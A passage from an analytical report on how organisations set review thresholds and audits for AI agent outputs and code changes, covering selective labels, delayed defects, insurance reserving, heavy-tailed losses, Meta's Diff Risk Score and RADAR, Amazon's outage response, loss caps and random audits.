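Neither method provides information about outputs that every reviewer blocks. Standard statistical corrections give more weight to released outputs when most others of their kind were blocked, so they require every kind of output to have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people always decide the obvious cases the same way. If no reviewer has ever let an agent delete a production database, there are no outcomes of that action to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that every case could have been labelled and that the recorded features explain which ones were.

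Without such assumptions, one can still give a range for the number of failures. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar problem at a company that made very small loans. The company could check its algorithm against repayment records when the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, but it had no records for applicants the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. Similarly, if a new risk score would let through 60 outputs that reviewers blocked, nobody knows how many of those would have failed. If 20 of the other outputs it lets through are known to have failed, its total number of failures is between 20 and 80. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows such ranges by combining data from a randomised trial of two review processes. The range for financial losses may have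 no useful upper limit, because losses are heavy-tailed and any of the 60 blocked outputs could have caused an extreme one.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the same problem in medicine to work from 1983 on *verification bias*, which arises when doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. A hospital that counts untested patients as healthy makes the same mistake as an organisation that counts AI outputs as safe because no harm was reported. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) instead assigns untested patients an estimated probability of disease. In a sepsis recognition task, this reduced bias against some groups of patients without lowering overall accuracy.

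An organisation can avoid the main problem in the deletion example by recording what reviewers found as well as what happened afterwards, so that a stopped deletion counts as harmful. But that label is a reviewer's opinion, and this approach provides no labels for outputs that reviewers never saw. *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) proposes having developers inspect the changes most likely to contain defects. This produces labels sooner, but mostly for changes that a model already rates as likely to be defective.

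### Tracing incidents to commits at Prime Video

Even after people notice a harm, they have to trace it to the output that caused it. Google's June 2025 outage, for example, required both faulty code and a later policy edit. An organisation that blames the last change before a failure would label the policy edit harmful and leave the code marked safe.

Attribution also tends to get harder with time, as logs expire and people change jobs. Suppose the chance of tracing a failure to its cause halves with every year of lag. Even if the organisation waited until every failure had happened, it would correctly label 86% of the defects in the quick kind of output from the earlier example and 17% of those in the slow kind. Most of the slow failures would again be missing from the training data.

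Amazon's video service, Prime Video, has better records than most. After certain incidents, its engineers must write a report explaining the root cause and linking to the commits responsible. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used these reports to train a classifier that could replace the company's blanket freezes on code changes during live sport. They began with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes. An AI model extracted the references to the relevant code reviews, which was difficult because teams wrote their reports in different formats. The researchers then kept only the 40 software packages with the most linked reviews, which left 100 reviews. After removing commits whose link to an incident they didn't trust, they had 149 risky commits. They added 2,831 other commits so that risky ones made up 5% of the dataset, about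 the rate at Prime Video.

The drop from 377 to 149 is partly due to reports falling outside the 40 packages or the three programming languages in the study, so it doesn't measure how often attribution failed. Kurup and colleagues don't say how many reports they lost at each step or how 100 reviews produced 149 commits. They do say that some faulty changes never lead to a report. Choosing the packages with the most linked reviews also favours components that fail often, so a component that failed once, disastrously, would probably be missing from the data.

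The best classifier found 79% of the risky commits, and 93% of the commits it flagged were risky. That works out to roughly 127 flagged commits, about 9 of them false alarms, and about 32 risky commits missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model asked to judge the commits directly after seeing six labelled examples, found nearly as many of the risky ones, but only 16% of the commits it flagged were risky. The size of a change was a weak proxy for risk here too. On F1, which combines the share of risky commits found with the share of flagged commits that were risky, a classifier that used only size-related features scored 0.57, against 0.81 for one that used only features of the code's structure, such as its complexity.

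These are good results for so few examples, but they only measure how well the classifier predicts incidents that engineers reported and linked. If 2% of the 2,831 "safe" commits contained a defect that had not yet surfaced, and the classifier missed all of them, it would have found 57% of the faulty commits instead of 79%. The researchers also split the data at random, so the classifier could train on later commits and be tested on earlier ones. In real use, it would have to score new commits using only the labels available that day. The researchers plan to test this next.

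### Do severe failures surface later?

Training would suffer most if the costliest failures were also the slowest to surface. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 defects in the first example cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost $1 million each. The ten then account for 91% of the total loss. If all 1,000 defects have a median lag of 0.7 years, there is a 20% chance that none of the ten surfaces within 60 days. If the ten instead have a median lag of five years, that chance is 80%, and the organisation would most likely train its score on about 150 small failures and no large ones.

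The evidence doesn't establish that this generally happens. Cabral and colleagues recorded how long defects stayed hidden but not how much harm they did, and the kernel figures also leave out harm. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was both old and serious, but Anthropic was searching for flaws that others had missed, so it was bound to find some old ones. CrowdStrike's defect caused one of the largest outages on record after less than five months, and Google's caused an outage after two weeks.

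Longer delays could plausibly go with either larger or smaller losses. Defects that cause frequent failures are usually found while the software has few users, so those that survive until it is widely used can do more damage. But people look harder for faults in systems where failure would cause large losses. Severe failures are also hard to miss once they start, which shortens the time between the trigger and the discovery, but not the time before the trigger. An organisation could compare lags with losses in its own records, but those records will underrepresent the slow, severe failures it wants to know about.

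### How insurers reserve for losses not yet reported

Insurers must publish annual accounts before all the year's claims have come in. An accident in December may lead to a claim in March and a settlement three years later. Insurers therefore estimate the cost of claims that are *incurred but not reported* (IBNR) and set money aside. According to a study note from the Society of Actuaries (2023), people now often use the term for all outstanding claims, including those already reported.

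The standard tool is the *chain-ladder method*, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Loss Reserving* covers in detail. It assumes that losses from recent years will grow as losses from earlier years did. Suppose that an organisation groups its AI outputs by the year they took effect and adds up the losses known at the end of each following year, in thousands of dollars:

| Year of outputs | Known after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
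|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 120 | 180 | |
| 2025 | 160 | | |

Known losses from the 2023 and 2024 outputs grew from 220 to 330 between their first and second years, a factor of 1.5. Losses from the 2023 outputs then grew from 150 to 165 between the second and third years, a factor of 1.1. The 2024 outputs should therefore end up at $180 \times 1.1 = 198$, and the 2025 outputs at $160 \times 1.5 \times 1.1 = 264$. The expected total is 627, of which 505 is already known, so the organisation should reserve $122,000.

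This estimate assumes that no more losses appear after the third year. If losses eventually grow by another 20%, the total rises to about $752,000 and the reserve roughly doubles, to $247,000. The table can't be used to estimate that later growth, because no group of outputs is old enough. Mack's model, a widely used extension, adds a margin of error without assuming a particular distribution of losses, but it also relies on the growth already in the table.

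The method also estimates a total without identifying which outputs the missing losses will come from. An organisation could use it to correct the overall level of its scores, or make a separate table for each kind of output and correct each kind's scores separately. But with few losses in each table, one extreme loss could drastically change a growth factor.

### Estimates of asbestos losses, 1997 to 2025

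Insurers' reserves can be badly wrong when harm takes decades to appear, as happened with asbestos. Insurers sold liability policies to companies that used asbestos, and many of the people exposed to it fell ill 20 to 50 years later. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, has repeatedly estimated what US property and casualty insurers will ultimately pay for asbestos claims.

In 1997, A.M. Best estimated the final cost of asbestos claims to U.S. insurers at $40 billion. It raised the estimate to $65 billion in May 2001, when Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001) reported that commercial insurers' combined reserves for asbestos and environmental claims were almost 50% too low. In December 2012 the asbestos estimate rose from $75 billion to $85 billion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses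 to $85 billion* (2012). By 2016 it had reached $100 billion, two and a half times the 1997 figure, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Estimate for net ultimate U.S. asbestos losses increased to US$100 billion* (2016).

The last two increases came when insurers had almost used up the previous estimate. By 2012 they had paid or reserved $74 billion of an expected $75 billion, and were adding about $2 billion in new losses each year. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that by 2016 they had paid or reserved nearly the full $85 billion estimated in 2012. AM Best blamed the continuing uncertainty on changing litigation strategies and on advances in diagnosis and treatment. Such changes affect claims from every past year of exposure at once, but the chain-ladder method assumes that the growth of a year's losses depends only on their age.

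AM Best's estimate of asbestos losses has stayed at $100 billion since 2016, which may mean that the increases are over. Another wouldn't be surprising, though, because in December 2025 AM Best put the portion insurers had not yet funded at only about $3 billion, and Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline* describes a second consecutive yearly rise in asbestos losses. The figures are one agency's judgements, not the results of a single chain-ladder table, so they show how hard the forecast was but don't measure the error of any one method.

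### When a survival model can repair the score

Medical researchers have to analyse trials before every patient has died or recovered, and the *survival models* they use can also correct a risk score. The basic change is to stop labelling quiet outputs as safe. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that an output with features $x$ will ever cause harm, $G(a)$ the share of harms that surface by age $a$, and $g(t)$ the corresponding density at lag $t$. An output that failed at lag $t$ contributes $p(x)\,g(t)$ to the likelihood, the quantity that the fitting program maximises. An output that has reached age $a$ without failing contributes

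$$1 - p(x)\,G(a)$$

When $p(x)$ is 10% and $G(a)$ is 15%, as in the 60-day example, an output that has caused no trouble so far still has an 8.6% chance of being defective. The ordinary label sets that chance to zero. If slow kinds of output have their own lag curves, estimating a separate $G$ for each kind can restore the correct ranking.

Training a score on delayed outcomes requires some outputs old enough for their failures to have surfaced. Sixty days of records aren't enough to distinguish many slow defects from a few quick ones. If there are 1,000 defects with a median lag of 0.7 years, about 78 will surface in the first 30 days and 72 in the next 30. If there are 300 defects with a median lag of 60 days, about 88 will surface in the first 30 days and 62 in the next 30. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, even though the first case has more than three times as many defects.

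Failures in new outputs also have to take about as long to appear as failures in old ones did. This may not hold if a new AI model makes different mistakes, or if a new way of searching for bugs finds them sooner. Among outputs with the same features in the scoring model, how long the organisation has watched an output must be unrelated to how dangerous it is. People must also be able to trace late failures back to their outputs as reliably as early ones. If late failures are harder to trace, the scoring model will treat some outputs that failed as if they never had.

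Reanalyzing past data can't recover outcomes that had no chance of being recorded. A company that began using agents in 2025 has no ten-year-old outputs, and if every reviewer blocks a certain kind of action, the company never learns how often those actions would have done harm. Its records also can't show the harm from a defect whose trigger doesn't exist yet. Lag data from the Linux kernel can fill some of the gap if the company is willing to assume that its own defects will behave similarly. Otherwise it needs new labels, for example from full reviews of randomly chosen outputs. Reviewers can find a fault before its trigger exists only if the fault is visible in the work itself.

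## Setting the review threshold

An organisation has to choose a review threshold however it gets its labels. A lower threshold means more reviews and fewer failures that nobody reviews, so the organisation has to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents.

### When a review pays for itself

Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one output, including the reviewer's time and any delay, and let $v$ be the share of its expected loss that a review prevents. If the organisation wants to keep its total expected cost as low as possible, it should review an output with features $x$ when

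$$v \times E[L \mid x] > c$$

If a review costs $30 and prevents half of the expected loss, every output with an expected loss above $60 is worth reviewing. When reviewers don't have time for all of those, each review also takes time they could have used to prevent a loss elsewhere. The threshold then has to rise until they have time to review every flagged output.

The riskiest outputs aren't always the best ones to review. Suppose a change to some timing code has an expected loss of $1,000, but its faults are so hard to spot that a review prevents only 2% of that loss, or $20. A change to a refund rule has an expected loss of $200, and a review prevents half of it, or $100. If each review costs $30, the organisation should review the refund rule and find another safeguard for the timing code.

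The share $v$ is hard to measure, even for a company with plenty of data. Meta gives each code change a Diff Risk Score, an AI model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a serious incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, Meta's system assigned an extra expert reviewer and showed the author a warning that they could dismiss by giving a reason. Reviewers of those changes left 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to releasing it rose by only 0.45%.

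So the delay was small, but the trial didn't measure $v$. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that comments and scores don't directly measure whether review prevents incidents. The lower scores are especially weak evidence, because authors could see the warning and often reworked their changes until it disappeared.

A reviewer also has to find the fault inside a flagged change. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to help by highlighting the passages that the scoring model weighted most heavily. On changes that had caused outages, the top two passages included the faulty lines 54% of the time. Of the 55 feedback responses from engineers, 48 were negative, though few engineers responded and they were self-selected.

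### Why a heavy tail blurs the cutoff

An organisation that knows $c$ and $v$ still needs to know the expected loss of outputs near the threshold. Suppose losses from failures follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000, so the mean loss is $1,000 \times \alpha/(\alpha-1)$ dollars. The same $30 review, which prevents half of the loss, then pays for itself when the chance of failure is above $60 divided by the mean loss.

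| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Mean loss per failure | Chance of failure above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $21,000 | 0.29% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | 0.55% |
| 1.2 | $6,000 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | 2.0% |

The right cutoff at $\alpha = 1.5$ is seven times the one at 1.05, and few organisations could tell those exponents apart. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of losses. If the true value is 1.2, an organisation with 100 recorded losses would typically get a 95% interval of about 0.96 to 1.44, so the cutoff could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. With 1,000 losses, which very few organisations will have, the cutoff could still be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

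Looking only at outputs near the threshold makes the problem worse, because they include so few failures. At $\alpha = 1.1$, ten failures near the threshold have a 0.5% chance of including one of the extreme losses that account for half the mean, so their average loss will usually be far below the true mean.

If losses from a failure follow the same distribution for every output, ranking outputs by their chance of failure gives the correct order of review, whatever the tail exponent. The organisation may still not know how far down the ranking to continue reviewing.

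If exponents of 1.1 and 1.5 seem equally likely, the organisation should average the two mean losses, which gives $7,000 and a review threshold of 0.86%. Using the middle exponent, 1.3, gives a mean of only $4,333 and a threshold of 1.4%, so the organisation would review too little. An unnecessary review wastes at most $30, while skipping one that would have prevented $200 of expected loss costs a net $170. If reviewers have time to spare, that difference is a reason to set the threshold low.

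### Percentile and absolute thresholds

Many organisations flag a fixed percentage of outputs for review instead of estimating losses. Suppose a company handles 10,000 outputs a month and reviews the riskiest 10%, leaving 9,000 unread. If volume quadruples and the mix stays the same, 36,000 will go unread. At an average expected loss of $5 per unread output, the monthly expected loss rises from $45,000 to $180,000, even though the threshold is still 10%.

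An absolute threshold, such as an expected loss of $60, gives the same growth as a percentile threshold only while the mix of outputs is constant. Suppose reviewers check the riskiest 10% of 10,000 outputs a month, and a new agent adds 10,000 more, each with an expected loss of $100 and a higher score than any of the old ones. The riskiest 10% would then be 2,000 of the agent's outputs. The agent's other 8,000 would go through unread, along with the 1,000 old outputs that reviewers used to check. With the $60 threshold, reviewers would see all 10,000 of the agent's outputs. If the agent's outputs were trivial instead, the percentile threshold would send twice as many of the old outputs to review, even though they would be no riskier than before.

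The absolute threshold has drawbacks too. It requires risk scores in monetary terms that stay comparable over time, and it can suddenly give reviewers ten times as much work. A percentile threshold requires only a ranking, and the workload grows no faster than the number of outputs.

Neither type limits the total loss from unread outputs. A company could limit it by setting a monthly budget for the expected loss from those outputs and lowering the threshold as volume grows. The decision rule doesn't require such a budget, because if one review isn't worth its cost, 36,000 of them aren't either. But under the rule, a loss of $10 million counts as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $10,000. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million has good reason to pay extra to avoid that loss.

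### Incidents caught and loss caught

People usually judge a threshold by the share of incidents it catches, which can be very different from the share of losses. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 99 cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, for a total of $10.99 million. A threshold that catches 60 of them would be reported as catching 60% of incidents, but those 60 account for 96% of the losses if they include the $10 million incident and about 5% if they don't.

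If the score is as likely to flag the expensive incident as any other, it has a 60% chance of catching it, and the expected share of the loss caught is also 60%. Counting incidents then gives, on average, an accurate estimate of the share of the loss caught. But the share in any single year will differ from that average, and a count can't show whether the score is less likely to flag expensive incidents.

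Meta's published results for the Diff Risk Score are counts of this kind. The company used to stop most code changes during busy periods such as Black Friday. Release engineers first decided what to hold back. Experts later listed the parts of the code that were off limits, and a statistical model then replaced the lists. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared that model with language models trained on past incidents. They tested each on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused a severe incident.

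When Meta held back the riskiest 10% of changes, it caught 27.9% of the incidents using the older model and 42.3% using the best language model. When it held back 50%, it caught 84.6% and 88.5%, respectively. Meta uses the 50% level at its busiest times and a 5% level at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix faults. This fits the decision rule, since the same fault does more harm when more people are using the service or when repairs take longer.

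The language model's results also show how much an incident would have to cost for extra review to pay, again assuming that a review costs $30 and prevents half of the loss:

| Changes, by score | Number of changes | Severe incidents | Changes per incident | Average incident cost at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 18,105 | 129 | 140 | $8,400 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 514 | $31,000 |
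| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 2,586 | $155,000 |

If severe incidents cost $1 million on average, even the safest half would be worth reviewing. But Meta's engineers had normally reviewed these changes once already, so the first review had missed these incidents. If a second review prevented only 5% of the loss, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. Abreu and colleagues don't give the average cost of an incident, so there is no way to tell which threshold is right. They acknowledge that they measure only the share of incidents caught and that the impact of incidents matters too.

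At the rates in their test, each half of the later randomised trial would have contained about 70 severe incidents. That is enough to detect a halving of incidents, but too few to detect a 10% fall and far too few to compare losses.

At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues tried nine thresholds and kept the one with the best F1. They wanted to prioritize catching risky commits over avoiding false alarms, but F1 weights the two equally and doesn't account for the size of the incident. With their threshold, about one in 89 unflagged commits was risky. On the same assumptions about reviews, checking all the unflagged commits would pay for itself if the average incident cost more than about $5,350, and an outage during a live match could easily cost more. They list calibrating the threshold against business impact as future work.

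### How Meta's RADAR lets code through without a human reviewer

By 2025 Meta was using the score to let changes through as well as to hold them back. Meta (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on its services. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system in which a low score can help a change skip human review.

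Meta built it because AI agents were producing more code than people could read. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with agents responsible for over 80% of the increase, and the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

RADAR sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Many come from an AI agent that follows a *runbook*, a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Most changes then have to pass three layers of checks. First, fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to US financial reporting law. Second, the Diff Risk Score must be below a threshold that depends on who or what wrote the change. Third, an AI reviewer reads the change and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every part of it belongs to a safe category, such as tidying or adding tests. Changes also have to pass automated tests.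 A change that fails any layer goes to a person.

| Source of the change | Score threshold | Main additional conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation with no AI generation | None | Prior approval of the transformation itself, with no AI review of each change |
| AI runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Other AI runbooks and bots | Safest 20% | For runbooks, the same record check and daily cap |
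| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Eligible author, no excluded files |

Each part of Meta can adjust these thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the score for changes by bots, relying on the AI reviewer instead. After RADAR approves a bot's change, a person can still reject it during a set waiting period. Changes by human authors can be approved at two levels. At the lower level, the author can release the change at once and a person reviews it afterwards, while a change that meets the stricter level needs no human review.

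To pass the 60-day record check, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reversed or rejected, and released some minimum number of changes. This is sensible but limited evidence of how often a runbook fails. A runbook that causes an incident in 0.3% of its changes has a 5% chance of releasing 1,000 without one. Liu, Jabre and colleagues put the ordinary rate at Meta at about 0.2%, so a clean record of 1,000 changes can't show that a runbook's changes are even as safe as the average change there. Sixty days is also too short for many latent defects to surface, and a record without incidents doesn't show how much harm the first one will cause.

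Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. If a runbook starts making the same mistake in every change and nobody notices for five days, a cap of 10 allows 50 faulty changes and a cap of 2,000 allows 10,000. Runbooks with the best records get the highest caps, so a new fault in one of them could affect the most changes.

### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them, or 62%. During this period, Meta relaxed a score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate. They report that the changes RADAR released caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them at one third the rate.

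These figures are impressive for a system that handles up to 25,000 changes a day. They don't show that RADAR's review is safer than human review, because Meta didn't assign changes at random. RADAR is meant to select easy changes, and that alone could explain much of the gap. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskiest half, even without RADAR's other filters.

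The results also don't establish that relaxing the threshold was safe. Adams and colleagues say that safety hasn't worsened as approval has widened, but the incident and reversal rates pool all the changes from before and after the threshold moved. If half of the changes came before the move, with incidents at 1% of the ordinary rate, and half came after it, at 3%, the pooled rate would be 2%, or one fiftieth, of the ordinary rate, even though the incident rate had tripled. To judge the move, Meta would need the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles. It could have sent a random half of those to human reviewers, much as it randomised the extra reviews for its riskiest changes. Adams and colleagues also warn that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

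The comparison counts incidents but ignores how much damage each one did. If ordinary changes cause incidents at a rate of 0.2%, a rate one fiftieth as high would produce about 21 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 changes. If 20 of them had done the usual amount of damage and one had done about 1,000 times as much, the average loss per change would have matched that of other changes. An incident that large is possible when losses are heavy-tailed, but it probably would not have appeared among only about 21 incidents.

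The best argument for skipping review comes from a footnote. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This apparently means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught them. If so, $v$ was zero for these incidents, and human review would have taken time without preventing any of the losses. However, the experts worked at the company that built the system and were judging after the fact.

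The Diff Risk Score covers only code. Meta says that configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and it has begun building separate models for them. New data triggered both the CrowdStrike and Google outages, so a strict threshold for code alone would have missed the final step in each.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Some review rules don't use a score. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any change made with AI help.

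Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers don't need such a sign-off, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The reporting suggests that people inside Amazon were more worried about AI than the statement implies. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for using generative AI weren't fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Safety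 Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the extra checks apply for 90 days to about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

The reported sign-off rule selects changes by who made them and whether AI helped, which may predict the chance of a mistake. The 90-day reset selects them by which system they affect, which is a better guide to how much damage a mistake would do. When losses are heavy-tailed, selecting by system is more likely to direct reviewers to the changes that could do the most damage, though a change to a minor system can still bring down a major one that depends on it.

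If Amazon's account is correct, a rule about AI-written code wouldn't have applied to the incident. A rule about AI-assisted changes might have, if the engineer had mentioned the advice. But a senior engineer could have trusted the same wiki. Amazon mostly blames its own systems, which it says let one person's error have a wider impact than it should have.

### Capping losses instead of predicting them

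An organisation can limit that kind of impact by capping losses, even if it doesn't know which change will go wrong.

Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and that a cap stops any loss from exceeding $M$. The mean loss is then

$$1 + \frac{1 - M^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

At $\alpha = 1.1$, the mean is 11 without a cap and about 6 with a cap of 1,000. The cap affects only about one loss in 2,000 but removes nearly half the expected loss. It also makes the mean much easier to estimate, because the standard deviation falls from infinity to about 33. The average of 1,000 capped losses therefore has a standard error of about 1.

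A cap on losses also makes review thresholds more reliable. In the earlier example, with a minimum loss of $1,000, the right cutoff changed by a factor of seven between exponents of 1.05 and 1.5. With a cap of $1 million, it ranges from about 0.9% to 2.0%, a factor of just over two. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the mean loss would be infinite without the cap, but with it the mean is about $11,000.

If losses are capped low enough, there is no need to estimate a tail exponent. When no loss can exceed $1,000, a $30 review that prevents half of the loss can be worth its cost only if the chance of failure is above 6%. An organisation that is confident its agent fails less often than that can let those outputs through without review.

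Caps work best for harms that software can measure and stop as they happen:

| Harm | Possible cap | What the cap leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Limits per payment and per day, or a prepaid account | Costs to people who were relying on the right payment |
| Deleted data | A limit on deletions per hour, with backups the agent can't reach | Work lost since the last backup |
| Faulty updates | Staged release | Faults that stay dormant until the release is complete |
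| Leaked customer records | A limit on how many records the agent can read | What people do with the records that leak |
| Leaked passwords or keys | Short-lived keys with few permissions | Anything an intruder does before the key expires |

A cap has to cover the total loss as well as the loss from each output. If 10,000 outputs share a fault and each has a limit of $1,000, the total loss can reach $10 million. Limits on single payments also fail if an agent can split one large payment into many small ones, which is why a daily limit matters. RADAR caps the number of changes, which limits how far a repeated mistake can spread but not how much damage a single bad change can do.

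Caps also block legitimate work. A company that caps its agent's payments at $1,000 will sometimes need to pay a supplier $50,000, and a person will have to approve that payment. The cap then acts as a review threshold, but it applies to a known sum rather than a predicted one.

Insurance and contracts that limit liability can cap what the organisation pays, but they leave the harm unchanged and move the rest of the cost to insurers, customers or the public. Some harms have no practical cap. Nobody can limit an injury after a machine has caused it, or make people forget a secret. A company that publishes a software library can't control how many others install it, so it can't cap the damage from a security flaw in its code.

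## What a random audit fraction can detect and estimate

Some harms have no practical cap, and outputs that could cause them may score low enough to go through unread. An organisation can still check some of these by auditing a random fraction $f$ of its unflagged outputs, with reviewers examining each one selected in full. An audit large enough to measure how common defects are can still be far too small to remove them or to estimate how much harm they will cause.

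### The chance of catching at least one defect

Suppose that $k$ unflagged outputs contain a serious defect, and that a reviewer who examines one of them recognises the defect with probability $d$. The chance that the organisation picks a particular defective output and the reviewer recognises its defect is $fd$, so the chance of missing it is $1 - fd$. If the picks and the reviews are independent, the chance of missing all $k$ is $(1-fd)^k$, and therefore

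$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1 - (1 - fd)^k$$

Suppose ten of a million outputs have serious defects and the reviewer is perfect, so $d = 1$. A 1% audit covers 10,000 outputs but has only a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, chance of catching at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the organisation needs to audit a fraction $f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, which costs about $7.8 million at $30 a review.

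If reviewers recognise only half of the defects they look at, the 1% audit has a 5% chance of catching one, and raising that chance to 95% requires auditing 52% of outputs.

| Defective outputs | Chance that a 1% audit catches one, $d = 1$ | The same, $d = 0.5$ | Fraction needed for a 95% chance, $d = 1$ | The same, $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 95% | Impossible |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 26% | 52% |
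| 100 | 63% | 39% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

The chance of detection depends on the audit fraction and the number of defective outputs, $k$, but not on the total number of outputs. A 1% audit is therefore likely to catch a mistake that an agent makes a thousand times, but likely to miss one that it makes ten times. When a few defects account for most of the loss, $k$ should count only those few.

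### How often reviewers recognise a defect

For code, $d = 1/2$ is realistic but may be too high. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) traced known bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. People had caught about half of these bugs before merging the code. The count leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true share caught in review is probably lower.

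AI reviewers now do better on the same bugs. The top five findings of the best one that Yang and colleagues tested, based on Claude Opus 5, included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that surfaced afterwards. The second figure is the better guide to an audit, because audits are meant to find defects that earlier checks missed. AI reviewers did markedly worse on two large private codebases, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the code change itself.

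That is also why latent defects lower $d$. The odds that an AI reviewer would catch a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the change. At that ratio, a reviewer that catches 80% of visible bugs would catch about 60% of the others. A latent defect often depends on something outside the work under review, as FFmpeg's old numbering choice did, so even a careful reviewer may be unable to recognise it.

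An average value of $d$ can hide this problem. If reviewers always recognise five of the ten defects and never the other five, the average is one half, but even a 100% audit will miss the other five.

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 participants reviewed a code change containing two planted vulnerabilities. Reviewers with no special instructions found one vulnerability 3% of the time and the other 21% of the time. Those asked to look for security problems found them about 46% and 62% of the time, and adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. At $d = 3\%$, reviewers who read all million outputs would have only a 26% chance of recognising at least one of the ten defects.

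Rarity seems to lower $d$. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When six of the radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were positive, they missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, such as the radiologists knowing that the second session was a study. Defects in routine outputs are much rarer than one in a hundred, so a trial in which half the outputs are faulty will probably overestimate the share that auditors catch.

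Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check performance. An organisation could likewise plant known faults among the outputs it audits. If reviewers find 50 of 100 planted faults, $d$ is probably between 40% and 60% for faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to spot than the ones someone thought to plant.

### Finding one defect and removing them all

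An audit removes an expected share $fd$ of the defects, which can be much lower than its chance of catching at least one. With ten defects, a perfect reviewer and a 26% audit, the chance of catching at least one defect is 95%, but the reviewer will find 2.6 on average and leave 7.4 in place. The chance of finding all ten is less than one in 700,000.

If reviewers recognise defects equally often whether the resulting loss is large or small, and they finish before any harm occurs, the expected share of the loss that they prevent is also $fd$. But when one defect accounts for most of the loss, a 1% audit with a perfect reviewer has a 99% chance of missing that defect and only a 1% chance of catching it and preventing most of the loss.

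Finding one defect can still lead to the others. If all ten came from the same faulty instruction to an agent, an engineer who traces the first one to that instruction can search for the rest. If the ten have nothing in common, finding one helps with the others only by showing that such defects exist.

### What a clean record of 1,000 outputs rules out

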